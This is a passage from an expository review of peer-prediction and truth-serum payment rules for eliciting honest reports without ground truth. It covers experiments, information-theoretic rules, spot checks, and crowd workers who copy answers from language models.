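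The announcement can change answers even when the scores don't reward the change. In a further experiment, 114 people voted on whether each participant should donate $4 to an American arts agency. When the vote was real, 44% were in favour, compared with 76% when it was hypothetical. Under the serum the vote was also hypothetical, but only 47% were in favour, close to the real result. Yet a vote in favour earned a score of 0.35 and a vote against earned −0.10, so participants had moved away from the answer that turned out to score higher.

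Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) tested the serum on a much larger scale in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to flip a coin five times and paid them a cent for every "heads" they reported. If everyone had reported honestly, about 50% of the reported flips would have been tails. In the control group of 2,032 people, 43% were. The figure was 47% among 1,822 people who were told that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the top third would win 50 cents.

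The improvement is statistically clear, but the theory behind the serum can't explain it. The serum works when a person's own signal changes what she expects of others. One person's coin flip gives her no information about anyone else's, so she expects the same answer to score better whether she flipped heads or tails. Frank and colleagues found that people who reported more heads also predicted more heads from others, and took this as support for the serum's assumption. But the correlation is between *reports* and predictions, and it would also arise if people who cheat expect others to cheat.

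A similar experiment with dice and about 3,000 people had a similar result. Higher rolls paid more, and people under the serum exaggerated less than the control group. In the serum group, some people could see the current score of each answer while choosing, and others had only heard about the algorithm. The rolls they reported did not differ significantly.

The bonuses also departed from the theory, which assumes that pay rises in proportion to the score. Suppose the shop asks only about the blender and gives a fixed bonus to the third of buyers with the highest information scores, breaking ties at random. If everyone else is honest, a satisfied buyer has a 0.24 probability of winning the bonus whether she says "yes" or "no". "Yes" is more likely to be the winning answer, but she would be competing with more buyers who gave the same answer. Adding up scores over many questions, as these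 experiments did, should reduce this problem, but the proof no longer applies directly.

Two later studies were registered reports, for which reviewers approve the plan before the researchers collect data. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, repeated a study in which the serum had changed answers to four of seven questions on topics such as torture and free will. They had 706 British participants in four groups. One group answered under the serum, one received ordinary pay, one made the same predictions as the serum group but without a bonus, and one could win the serum group's bonus for the "quality" of their answers.

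Answers under the serum did not differ significantly from those under ordinary pay on any of the seven questions, though one had a p-value of 0.007006, just above the strict threshold of 0.007. The study could reliably detect only effects above a certain size, so Schoenegger and Verheyen call it a failed replication but reserve judgement on whether the serum is useful. Even a clear difference would not have shown that the answers were more honest, because nobody knows what the participants really thought about free will.

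In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams chose sensitive questions for which they could at least predict the direction of the effect. They assumed that people hide views that others disapprove of, so more honest participants should agree more often with statements expressing those views. In an earlier survey, according to Gao and colleagues, psychologists similarly admitted to more questionable research practices under the Bayesian truth serum than in a control group.

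The 877 participants answered ten questions in two sessions. Half of those under the serum won a bonus in each session, and one group received the first bonus before the second session, to build trust in the scheme. Contrary to the prediction, people under the serum agreed less often with the undesirable statements than people on ordinary pay did, and the early bonus made no significant difference.

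Neville and Williams conclude that the result casts serious doubt on the serum. Hearing about a truth-detecting algorithm may have made people more anxious to look good, or it may have made them read the questions more carefully. If most people reject a statement, someone who ticks boxes at random will agree with it more often than someone who reads it. Neville and Williams left out the usual attention checks because they wanted to see whether the serum would also reduce careless answers, so a lower average could mean either that people were more careful or that they were less candid.

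## Comparing answers across many questions, 2013 to 2022

When a shop asks about a single blender and receives only "yes" answers, it can't tell whether the buyers liked the blender or had arranged to say "yes". Asking about many blenders lets the shop tell the difference, because honest buyers agree more often about the same blender than about two different ones, whereas people who always say "yes" agree equally often about both. Since 2013, researchers have used this comparison to build payment rules that ask each respondent several similar questions and don't ask for predictions.

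### Agreement beyond chance

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh, in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed such a rule for yes/no questions. Suppose Alice and Bob have both tried blender 1, Alice has also tried blender 2, and Bob has also tried blender 3. The shop works out Alice's pay in two steps:

1. She gains a point if her answer about blender 1 matches Bob's.
2. She loses a point if her answer about blender 2 matches Bob's answer about blender 3.

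Suppose each blender is independently good or bad, with the usual probabilities. Two honest buyers agree about the same blender with probability 0.53 + 0.13 = 0.66, and about different blenders with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Each therefore earns an average of

0.66 − 0.58 = 0.08.

If both always say "yes", they earn 1 − 1 = 0, and if both flip coins, they average 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Anyone who ignores the blenders when answering averages 0 whatever the other person does, because her answers are no more likely to match the other person's on the same blender than on different ones.

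The subtraction also removes the penalty on minority views. A dissatisfied buyer still thinks her peer is probably satisfied, but her own experience leads her to put the chance that her peer says "no" at 0.433 for the same blender, compared with 0.3 for any other. Answering "no" therefore earns her 0.133 on average, and answering "yes" earns 0.567 − 0.7 = −0.133. For a satisfied buyer, the figures are 0.057 for "yes" and −0.057 for "no".

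This calculation assumes that each answer counts equally in bonuses and penalties, as Dasgupta and Ghosh's theorem requires. If one of Alice's answers counted only towards a bonus, she would be rewarded simply for agreement on that question and would say "yes" even if she was dissatisfied.

A buyer who swaps "yes" and "no" while her peer is honest averages −0.08. If both swap, they average 0.08, the same as honest buyers, but Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this joint swap unnatural and risky. They prove that honesty is an equilibrium. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays more, assuming that respondents treat the questions alike before working on them. They need this assumption because the rule would also reward two buyers who judged every blender by its colour.

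Dasgupta and Ghosh were mainly concerned with effort. Students grading each other's homework, for example, or online workers checking images for adult content, might save time by approving everything. In the blender example, a buyer who skips the work earns nothing on average. If trying a blender takes a dollar's worth of effort, the shop must pay more than $12.50 a point, and honest buyers then earn an average of just over a dollar per blender. Some of them will lose money on a particular comparison. To prevent that, Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding a point to every payment, which raises the average to about $13.50.

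A shop can make the payments steadier by averaging over more comparisons. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (Kong, Ma and Wu, 2019) does this for two hospitals that sell labels for medical images. Each hospital's payment is its average agreement with the other on the same image, minus their average agreement across all pairs of different images.

It is still an equilibrium for nobody to work, although it pays nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that a few trusted raters are enough to remove this equilibrium, even if the organiser doesn't know who they are, but the payments may have to be very large. If one peer in a hundred is trustworthy and the rest always say "yes", a buyer who tries the blender and reports honestly earns only 0.0008 points on average. The shop would have to pay more than $1,250 a point to make a dollar's worth of effort worthwhile.

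### More than two answers

Counting exact matches can fail when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose a good blender leaves 50% of its buyers very satisfied, 40% fairly satisfied and 10% dissatisfied, while a bad one leaves 20%, 30% and 50%. A fairly satisfied buyer has a little evidence that the blender is good. This raises the chance that her peer is fairly satisfied by 0.7 percentage points and the chance that her peer is very satisfied by 2.1 points, so she earns more by reporting that she is very satisfied.

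The correlated agreement rule of Shnayder and colleagues (2016) solves this by changing what counts as a match. For each pair of signals a and b, let

Δ(a, b) = P(a, b) − P(a)P(b),

where P(a, b) is the probability that two buyers of the same blender have signals a and b. The second term is the probability of the same pair when the buyers have different blenders. In the example, Δ has these values:

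| | Very satisfied | Fairly satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied | +0.0225 | +0.0075 | −0.0300 |
| Fairly satisfied | +0.0075 | +0.0025 | −0.0100 |
| Dissatisfied | −0.0300 | −0.0100 | +0.0400 |

The rule treats any pair of answers with a positive Δ as a match. "Very satisfied" therefore matches "fairly satisfied", and a fairly satisfied buyer no longer has a reason to exaggerate. As before, the shop rewards matches on the same question and penalises matches between answers to different questions.

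When both buyers are honest, each earns the sum of the positive entries, 0.08. Other strategies change which entries count, but no choice of entries can add up to more than the positive ones alone. Randomising only averages over such choices, so it cannot earn more either. If a buyer ignores her signal, whole rows or columns count together, and each of these sums to zero.

This makes the rule informed truthful. It isn't strongly truthful in this example, because two buyers who say "very satisfied" whenever they are at all satisfied also earn 0.08 each. The shop then can't tell the two kinds of satisfied buyer apart.

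The shop only needs to know which entries are positive, and if it doesn't know, it can estimate this from many reports. The limit of 0.08 applies whichever pairs the shop counts as matches, so two buyers cannot beat honesty by exploiting a mistake in the estimate, as long as the estimate comes from other people's reports. But a mistake may reduce what honest buyers earn, so the guarantee becomes approximate.

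### Paying for information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, give a general explanation of why such rules work. A respondent's strategy turns her signal into a report, possibly with some randomness. This step can destroy information about her peer's signal but cannot create any. If the organiser pays for the information that one report carries about another, nobody can gain by *garbling* her signal in this way.

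One measure of that information is *mutual information*. For two reports X and Y, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) ln [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers. For two honest buyers in the original yes/no example, it is

0.53 ln(0.53/0.49) + 2 × 0.17 ln(0.17/0.21) + 0.13 ln(0.13/0.09) ≈ 0.0175.

The information is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The amount of information is also how much trying the blender improves a buyer's forecast of her peer, raising her expected logarithmic score from −0.611 to −0.593.

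That connection gives a short proof that garbling cannot raise the payment. Let X be Alice's signal, X′ her report and Y Bob's report. Then

I(X′; Y) = E[ln P(Y | X′)] − E[ln P(Y)],

where E means the average. The first term is the expected score of a forecaster who sees Alice's report and predicts Bob's. A forecaster who sees Alice's *signal* could garble it in the same way and make the same prediction. Because the logarithmic rule is proper, he does at least as well by stating P(Y | X) instead. The second term doesn't depend on what Alice does, so

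I(X′; Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Alice therefore does best by being honest, whatever Bob's strategy is. Mutual information is symmetric, so the same is true for Bob. If both are honest, they each earn at least as much as they would under any other pair of strategies.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove the same for a family of measures. One of them adds up the absolute differences between P(x, y) and P(x)P(y). In the yes/no example, all four absolute differences are 0.04, so the total is 0.16. Half of that, 0.08, is the average payment to honest buyers under the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh. But their rule keeps the signs of the differences, which is why it isn't dominantly truthful. If Bob swaps his answers, Alice averages −0.08 by being honest and 0.08 by swapping too.

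The logarithmic measure also penalises exaggeration that correlated agreement does not penalise. With three possible answers, honest buyers earn 0.0207 each. If both say "very satisfied" whenever they are at all satisfied, they earn 0.0175 each.

The Bayesian Truth Serum also fits this account. Kong and Schoenebeck show that when everyone is honest, the mechanism's average information score is the mutual information between a respondent's signal and the state of the world, given a peer's signal. In the blender example, this is the 0.084 calculated earlier.

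To pay for mutual information directly, the shop has to know how often each pair of answers occurs. Kong and Schoenebeck assume infinitely many questions, so that the observed frequencies are exact. With few questions, lying can earn more than honesty. Suppose Alice and Bob review only two blenders, and the shop calculates mutual information from those two pairs of answers. The result is ln 2 if each reviewer gives one "yes" and one "no", and zero otherwise. If both are honest, the probability of getting ln 2 is 0.196, so each earns 0.136 on average. If Alice flips coins instead, her two answers differ more often, which raises the probability to 0.21 and her average to 0.146.

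### The determinant rule

In 2019, Kong found a measure that an organiser can estimate without bias from a few questions. With two possible answers, it starts from the *determinant* of the table of joint probabilities:

P(yes, yes) × P(no, no) − P(yes, no) × P(no, yes) = 0.53 × 0.13 − 0.17² = 0.04.

The determinant is zero if the two people's answers are unrelated. Suppose Alice answers "yes" with probability x when she is satisfied and y when she is not. Her strategy multiplies the determinant by x − y, and Bob's strategy multiplies it by a similar factor. The factor is 1 for an honest respondent, −1 for one who swaps her answers, and 0 for one who ignores her signal. All other strategies give factors between −1 and 1. If the shop pays in proportion to the square of the determinant, Alice cannot do better than answering honestly, whatever Bob's factor is.

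To estimate the square, Kong splits the questions into two groups, calculates a determinant from the counts in each, and multiplies the two. With four blenders, each group has two. The determinant for a group is 1 if Alice and Bob each give one "yes" and one "no" and agree about both blenders. It is −1 if they each give one of each and disagree about both, and zero otherwise. Two honest buyers average

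2 × 0.53 × 0.13 − 2 × 0.17² = 0.08

per group. The groups are independent, so the average payment is 0.08² = 0.0064.

Each group needs at least as many questions as there are possible answers, because otherwise the determinant is always zero. The rule therefore needs at least four yes/no questions, or ten questions with five-star ratings.

Here is what Alice earns on average under three of the rules, assuming infinitely many questions for mutual information:

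| What they do | Agreement beyond chance | Mutual information | Determinant rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.08 | 0.0175 | 0.0064 |
| Alice flips a coin for half her answers, Bob is honest | 0.04 | 0.0039 | 0.0016 |
| Alice always says "yes", Bob is honest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice swaps, Bob is honest | −0.08 | 0.0175 | 0.0064 |
| Both swap | 0.08 | 0.0175 | 0.0064 |

The shop can scale each column as it likes, so only comparisons within a column matter. For half the work, Alice earns a quarter of the full payment under the determinant rule and slightly less than a quarter under mutual information. Kong and Schoenebeck conclude more generally that, under mutual information, a respondent who chooses between working properly and not working at all does best to make the same choice for every question.

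The determinant rule also makes pay very uncertain. In the example, honest buyers get nothing about 96% of the time and otherwise gain or lose a point. If trying four blenders takes four dollars' worth of effort, the shop has to pay more than $625 a point, and an honest buyer who loses a point would lose that much.

The rule also fails if there are more possible answers than underlying states. With three levels of satisfaction but only two kinds of blender, good and bad, the determinant is zero even when everyone is honest, so every strategy has an average score of zero. Kong's strict guarantee therefore applies only when an honest peer's signals give a nonzero determinant.

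### Why relabelling still pays

Under the determinant rule, a buyer who always swaps "yes" and "no" earns her full payment, even if everyone else is honest. Her reports contain as much information as honest ones, and anyone who knew about the swap could decode them. The shop doesn't know about it, so it will misread her reports.

The earlier argument that a rule can't always pay honesty more than relabelling used two answers and one swap. Kong and Schoenebeck prove the result for any number of answers. Suppose a rule that doesn't know the prior always paid honesty strictly more than a rotation in which "very satisfied" becomes "fairly satisfied", "fairly" becomes "dissatisfied" and "dissatisfied" becomes "very satisfied". Consider three populations whose signals differ only by this rotation:

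1. Honest reports from the second population look just like rotated reports from the first, so honesty must pay less in the second population than in the first.
2. By the same reasoning, it must pay less in the third than in the second.
3. Another rotation leads back to the first population, where honesty must pay less than in the third.

Honesty in the first population would then have to pay less than itself, which is impossible.

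If the organiser doesn't know that respondents get similar signals, the same argument also applies when each respondent uses a different relabelling. Dasgupta and Ghosh avoid rewarding a respondent who swaps answers alone by assuming that effort makes each respondent more likely than not to be right, so honest answers tend to agree. This assumption doesn't help when respondents all swap their answers together.

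Kong and Schoenebeck's other 2016 paper showed how close a rule for a single question can come to this limit. Each respondent gives an answer and a prediction. The rule rewards individuals for agreeing and the group for disagreeing, so people who collude gain individually by agreeing but lower everyone's pay. Respondents earn strictly more in the honest equilibrium than in any other where everyone uses the same strategy, except those that only relabel the answers.

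Kong and Schoenebeck point out that relabelling saves no effort, and strangers who review blenders are unlikely to coordinate on it. But a group that wants to mislead the shop can reverse its reviews at no cost.

### One fact about the world

In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2020) break the tie with a little outside knowledge. They consider questions with a true answer that the organiser never sees. For the blender, the question is whether the design is good, and each buyer states a probability. If the shop knew the truth, it could pay each buyer with a proper scoring rule. It has only another buyer's unreliable "yes" or "no", so it corrects the score for the errors in that answer.

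Suppose the shop has worked out that good blenders get a "yes" 90% of the time and bad ones 50%. Let G be the score that a buyer's forecast would earn if the blender is good, and B the score if it is bad. The shop pays her

1.25G − 0.25B if her peer says "yes", and
2.25B − 1.25G if her peer says "no".

For a good blender, her average payment is

0.9 × (1.25G − 0.25B) + 0.1 × (2.25B − 1.25G) = G.

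The same calculation with equal weights gives B for a bad blender. She therefore earns, on average, what she would if the shop knew the truth, and she does best by stating her real probability.

The shop can estimate the error rates from how often two or three reviewers of the same blender say "yes". Suppose 60% of blender designs are good. With enough honest reviews, the shop can infer that 60% of designs get a "yes" from nine buyers in ten and 40% from five in ten. If every reviewer swaps "yes" and "no", it infers that 60% get a "yes" from one buyer in ten and 40% from five in ten. The reviews don't show which group contains the good blenders in either case.

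If the shop knows only that most designs are good, it can tell that the larger group is the good one. When everyone swaps, it then learns that "yes" is a bad sign and adjusts the payments. Under the logarithmic rule, a buyer who states her real probability averages −0.57, while one who reverses it, saying 27% when she means 73%, averages −1.08. This holds even if all the other buyers are swapping.

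The extra fact has to be about the world, not the reports. Assuming that "yes" is more common for good blenders wouldn't help, because a joint swap makes that false. The fact also has to distinguish the two possibilities. In the original example, half the designs are good, so the shop can't tell from that proportion which group is which. The method also can't correct answers that ignore the blender, since they contain no information about it.

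### Respondents who learn from their payments

Most of these guarantees assume that a respondent chooses one strategy and applies it to every question. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, study people who instead change strategy as they learn which ones earn more. Alice and Bob review one blender per round. Alice gains a point if her answer matches Bob's, and loses a point if it matches his answer from the round before. Bob is scored the same way. In each round, each of them can report their true opinion, report the opposite, or say "yes" or "no" regardless of their opinion.

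A common standard for successful learning is *no regret*, which means that in the long run a person earns on average at least as much as she would have by always using any one option. This standard does not ensure honesty. If Alice and Bob both alternate between "yes" and "no", their answers match in every round and never match those from the previous round, so each earns a full point per round. Each of the four fixed options would earn Alice an average of zero against Bob's alternating answers, so she has no regret.

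Feng and colleagues prove that for any payment rule based on a fixed number of past rounds, some no-regret learners will never settle on honesty. Kong and Schoenebeck rule out simple alternation by assuming that each respondent sees the questions in her own random order.

The result is more encouraging when people choose according to what each option would have earned so far. The total for "always yes" stays within a point of zero, because a "yes" from Bob that earns a point in one round loses a point in the next. The totals for honesty and swapping always add up to zero, so when one falls, the other rises. Once Bob is usually honest, Alice's total for honesty rises by nearly 0.08 a round in the blender example. This makes her more likely to be honest, which in turn encourages Bob to be honest. If Alice is honest while Bob swaps, both lose money until one of them changes.

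Feng and colleagues prove that two such learners will, with probability one, eventually either both be honest in every round or both swap in every round. The theorem doesn't establish which outcome is more likely. It requires each learner to favour options with higher totals, and to become almost certain to choose an option once its total is far enough ahead. A revised version of the paper adds a condition on how quickly this certainty must grow, because the original proof had a gap. The paper's simulations can't confirm the theorem because they used signals that violate one of its assumptions, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge in the revised version.

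The blender example violates the same assumption, which requires both kinds of agreement to be more likely than either kind of disagreement. The probability that Alice and Bob are both dissatisfied is 0.13, but the probability that Alice is satisfied and Bob is dissatisfied is 0.17. The theorem may well extend to this case, because honesty still earns more than swapping when the other person is honest, but Feng and colleagues have not proved that it does.

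The theorem also covers only two people and two possible answers. In a larger group, it applies to each pair separately, and different pairs may settle on different behaviour. Some buyers would then send the shop honest reviews while others sent reversed ones, and the payments would encourage both groups to continue.

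## Agreeing on something cheap, and checking a few answers, since 2016

Rules that compare answers across questions pay nothing to people who always say "yes", but they do pay people who answer according to something irrelevant that everyone can see. Suppose half of all blenders are white and half are black, regardless of quality, and Alice and Bob both say "yes" to white ones and "no" to black ones. Their answers always match on the same blender and match half the time on different ones. Under the rule that rewards the first kind of match and penalises the second, each earns an average of

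1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Two honest buyers earn only 0.08 each, and they have to try the blenders.

Colour is a *cheap signal* here, a feature that respondents can easily observe and agree on without examining the question. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) used such signals to make a general objection to peer prediction. Their main example is peer grading, in which students mark each other's essays. Any student can quickly see how long an essay is and whether it is full of grammatical mistakes. Judging the argument takes effort, and careful readers still disagree about it.

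That disagreement costs honest graders money. With k equally likely answers, a feature that everyone reads in the same way earns 1 − 1/k under the two-question rule, which is 0.8 for five-star ratings. Gao and colleagues show that honest answers earn less than this if there is any noise in them. In the blender example, the rules based on information favour colour even more strongly:

| Rule | Both honest | Both answer by colour |
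|---|---|---|
| Agreement beyond chance | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Mutual information | 0.0175 | 0.693 |
| Determinant rule | 0.0064 | 0.25 |

If Bob answers by colour, Alice earns nothing on average by being honest, because colour is unrelated to quality, so she does better to answer by colour too. If the shop pairs buyers at random under the two-question rule, answering by colour earns her more than honesty once more than about 14% of the other buyers do it.

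None of this contradicts the theorems behind these rules, which assume that each respondent has only one signal about each question.

### Why reports alone can't identify the right signal

A cleverer payment rule would not solve the problem. Suppose half of all blender models come in sturdy boxes, which arrive intact 90% of the time, and half come in flimsy boxes, which arrive intact 50% of the time. The box is unrelated to the quality of the blender. Buyers who say "yes" whenever the box arrives intact then send the same pattern of reports as honest buyers. The shop has to pay both groups alike, but the buyers who look only at the box save the effort of trying the blender.

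Gao and colleagues prove that for any rule that works without knowing how signals are distributed, and with as few as three respondents, there are situations in which everyone is better off reporting a signal that takes little effort to observe than being honest.

The theorem doesn't establish how common these situations are. Respondents can nearly always construct a suitable feature, for example by saying "yes" if a product's name starts with a letter from the first half of the alphabet. But strangers are unlikely to choose the same code. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, also think such codes are unlikely where many participants mean well, although they see no way to rule them out.

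Features that seem relevant are probably a greater danger, because people can agree on them without planning to. In Kong and Schoenebeck's example, a grader sees a top student's name and tidy grammar and gives a good mark to an essay with serious conceptual errors. Another hurried grader would probably do the same. They add that stereotypes about race and sex can also serve as low-effort signals.

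### Flat pay and a few checks

Gao and colleagues propose using *spot checks*, which compare some answers with a trusted evaluation. In peer grading, for example, a teaching assistant could mark a few essays. The organiser pays for a checked answer according to how well it agrees with the trusted one and pays a flat amount for every other answer, so nobody's pay depends on the other respondents.

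Let p be the probability of a check, W the flat payment and c the cost of effort. Let h be the average payment for an honest answer when the organiser checks it, and l the average for the best answer that takes no effort. An honest respondent expects

p × h + (1 − p) × W − c,

and one who makes no effort expects

p × l + (1 − p) × W.

The flat payment cancels out, so effort pays if

p ≥ c / (h − l).

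For the blenders, suppose the shop employs a tester whose verdicts are as reliable as an honest buyer's, and pays for checked answers by the two-question rule, with the tester as the peer. Honesty then earns 0.08 points per checked answer, and going by colour earns nothing. If trying a blender takes a dollar's worth of effort and a point is worth $50, the shop must check at least

1 / (50 × 0.08) = 25%

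of the answers. At $125 a point, 10% is enough.

Raising the payment per point doesn't raise the average cost, because at the minimum rate an honest buyer always earns an average of one dollar from the checks, just enough to cover her effort. But it makes her pay less predictable. At $125 a point, she loses $125 on about 2% of her reviews despite doing nothing wrong. Gao and colleagues set this problem aside by considering rewards such as grades, points and badges, and they count only the number of checks.

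The amount of checking needed also depends on the tester's accuracy. If the tester could always tell whether the design was good, honesty would earn 0.2 points, and at $50 a point the shop would need to check only 10% of answers. Signals that are easy to observe and related to quality raise the necessary rate. If going by brand earned 0.04 points against the original tester, the rate would double from 25% to 50%. If a glance at the brand predicted the tester's verdict as well as trying the blender did, no amount of checking would persuade buyers to try it, though Gao and colleagues point out that the organiser would then have no reason to want them to.

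According to Gao and colleagues, a peer-grading system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class.

### When checking needs less ground truth

An organiser could also check some answers and use peer prediction for the rest. In the blender example, this needs more checks than flat pay does, even though other people's reports provide extra information.

Suppose the shop pays $50 a point by the two-question rule for every answer, using the tester as the peer for checked answers and another buyer for the rest. If everyone is honest, each buyer earns $4 per blender, or $3 after subtracting her effort. If everyone goes by colour, each earns nothing when checked and $25 otherwise. Honesty pays at least as well only if

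3 ≥ 25 × (1 − p),

which means checking at least 88% of answers. Checking slightly fewer leaves colour as an equilibrium that pays more than honesty. The shop can reduce this rate by paying less for agreement between buyers, but never below the 25% that it would need with flat pay.

Gao and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. Their theorem applies if, without any checks, reporting the cheap signal would be an equilibrium and would pay everyone at least as much as honesty, even if honesty took no effort. Flat pay needs a certain minimum checking rate to make honesty each person's best choice whatever the others do. The combined rule needs at least that rate to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. They show that peer-prediction rules from twelve earlier papers meet these conditions, assuming that the cheap signal is the same for everyone and takes each possible value equally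 often.

The result therefore depends on what the organiser wants to guarantee. If a truthful equilibrium is enough, the two-question rule needs no checks, because at $50 a point a buyer who is the only one to skip the work gives up $4 to save $1. The organiser needs checks only if the truthful equilibrium must also pay at least as much as every other equilibrium. A later version, *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth*, keeps the claim but drops the original subtitle, "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". The new title is fairer, since peer prediction makes things worse only by this stricter standard.

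The theorem also assumes that the organiser checks every answer with the same probability. Gao and colleagues describe an alternative by Luca de Alfaro and others, which arranges students in a tree. Teachers check the students at the top, and the scheme scores each lower layer against the layer above. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the checks on the top layer are strong enough and every student knows which layer she is in. If each student were used to score five others, three layers would contain 31 students, and the teacher would check only the one at the top.

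All these schemes need a trusted evaluator. Kong and Schoenebeck object that checks are expensive, and impossible when opinions are highly subjective or individual, such as a diner's experience at a restaurant. Gao and colleagues suggest that a review site could hire an expert to eat there, but her visit is useful only if her experience tends to resemble other diners'.

### Paying for what the cheap signal leaves out

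If the shop knows that buyers may be answering by colour, it can compare only blenders of the same colour. Buyers who answer by colour then match as often on different blenders as on the same one, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0, while honest buyers still earn 0.08.

Kong and Schoenebeck extend this idea to several levels of effort. Their rule pays separately for each level, and only for information that lower levels don't already provide. In their example, graders can look at an essay's length, writing style or quality. They see length without error, and judge style correctly 90% of the time and quality 70% of the time. Among well-written essays, 80% are good, compared with 20% of badly written ones.

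A grader who looks only at length and style shares 0.919 nats of information with a thorough peer, and one who also judges quality shares 0.9305, so a rule that pays for all shared information would pay the first grader nearly 99% as much as the second. But if the organiser already knows what the peer thought of the length and style, the first grader adds only 0.0041 nats about the peer's view of quality, and the second adds 0.0115, 2.8 times as much.

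The organiser can then pay a great deal for information about quality and very little for the rest. Suppose careful grading takes 5 units of effort for each of two graders and 10 for each of the other eight. The cheapest payments that persuade the first two to grade carefully are about 424 units per nat for quality, 0.56 for style and almost nothing for length. At these rates, the other eight do best not to grade at all.

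The organiser gets the low-effort information from the graders themselves, who can report both their careful judgement and what a quick look would have suggested. As in the example of Maine and Florida, this relies on better-informed people knowing what the others will say. Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge that the assumption can fail if lazy graders collude on something that seems irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word.

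The version for a small number of essays also requires the organiser to know which signals are cheap and which are expensive. Another version estimates this from the reports, but its proof assumes infinitely many essays. In both versions, a grader has an incentive to work hard only if she believes that at least one other grader is working carefully. If she does, she gains nothing by varying her effort from essay to essay, just as under mutual information. Kong and Schoenebeck didn't test the rules on people, but suggested getting the cheap signal from graders who have only 15 seconds, or from machine learning.

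### Workers who ask the same language model

Online workers can now get a signal for almost any question with little effort by asking a language model. If several workers ask the same model, their answers will tend to agree, whether or not those answers are correct.

Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in July and August 2025. They suspected fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, of using a language model for at least one written answer, but over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They based these suspicions mainly on behaviour such as copying and pasting, and could not confirm them.

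Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had more direct evidence. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with 712,930 of their submissions on Prolific. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted ones. About half of the assisted submissions included multiple-choice answers, ratings or other restricted responses, which have no writing style to examine. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 that had an available payment decision and instructions that visibly prohibited AI.

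The 1% figure may be too low, because most of these workers also used other AI services. It may instead be too high, because the study included only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The workers' pay also didn't generally depend on agreeing with one another, whereas under peer prediction, copying could become more attractive as more people did it.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a survey of 100 researchers, 44 of whom had seen answers that they thought came from a language model. Of those 44, 32% cited high similarity between different workers' answers as a clue. A rule that pays for agreement would reward that similarity.

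In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose that the organiser also have a language model answer the questions. The organiser then applies the correlated agreement rule, but compares answers only between questions to which the model gave the same answer. A worker who merely copies the model should then earn close to nothing.

This works perfectly only if the organiser's copy of the answers accounts for everything that the workers' copies have in common. Suppose a model judges blenders by colour but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time, independently each time anyone asks. Two workers who copy it then earn 0.115 on average, still more than the 0.08 for honesty. At 5%, they earn 0.077, slightly less than honest workers.

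Zhang and colleagues tested how well the method's assumptions hold for five models, using human judgements of offensive comments and of competing chatbot answers. On one dataset, GPT-4's labels initially shared more information with human labels than two experts' labels shared with each other. By that measure, a lone worker could earn more by copying GPT-4 than an expert could by being honest, even if everyone else was honest. After the correction, the experts scored higher. Some correlation remained even when the organiser and the cheating worker used the same model, and often much more remained when they used different ones.

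They then replaced some of the human workers with simulated cheaters, including some who copied GPT-4, and also used GPT-4 for the correction. For the chatbot comparisons, the chance that a randomly chosen human outscored a randomly chosen cheater rose from 70% under ordinary correlated agreement to 85% with the correction. For the three kinds of label on offensive comments, it rose by only one or two percentage points. The method may do worse in practice, where the organiser doesn't know which model people are using.

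It is also weaker against workers who do the task and then combine their own answers with the model's, for example by reporting "yes" if either answer is "yes". Zhang and colleagues consider this unrealistic for workers who want to save effort, but warn that detecting it may require checking many answers against the truth.

### Where "yes" begins

Even without an easily observed signal to agree on, a respondent usually knows more than a yes/no form lets her report. A buyer might be delighted with her blender or barely satisfied, and she has to decide how satisfied she must be to answer yes. Frongillo and colleagues show that payment rules can lead people to change that threshold.

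Suppose a buyer's satisfaction is the sum of the blender's quality and her own luck, each of which follows the same bell curve. The shop asks buyers to say "yes" if their satisfaction reaches a certain level, as it does for 70% of them. A buyer who has only just reached that level thinks 62% of other buyers of the same blender will say "yes". But 70% say "yes" to blenders in general, so under the two-question rule she loses 0.08 points on average by saying "yes" and gains 0.08 by saying "no". She therefore says "no", even though the rule would reward truthful answers if every buyer were either satisfied or dissatisfied, with no degrees in between.

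Once borderline buyers switch, a "yes" means something slightly better than before, which gives the next group of buyers a reason to switch. If everyone adopted the best reply to the original line, the share of "yes" answers would fall from 70% to 56%. In this model, the share keeps falling towards 50% and stays there. The answers still carry information about the blenders, but the shop can't choose what "yes" means. Frongillo and colleagues point out that in a class with the same distribution, graders would end up marking half the assignments unsatisfactory, wherever the teacher had set the standard.

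Paying for plain agreement is worse. If the line starts slightly above the middle, a borderline buyer thinks most of her peers will say "no", so she says "no" too. This raises the line further, until everyone says "no". If it starts below the middle, everyone ends up saying "yes". An informative line can still be stable if people's impressions fall into clearly separate groups, because few people are then close to it.

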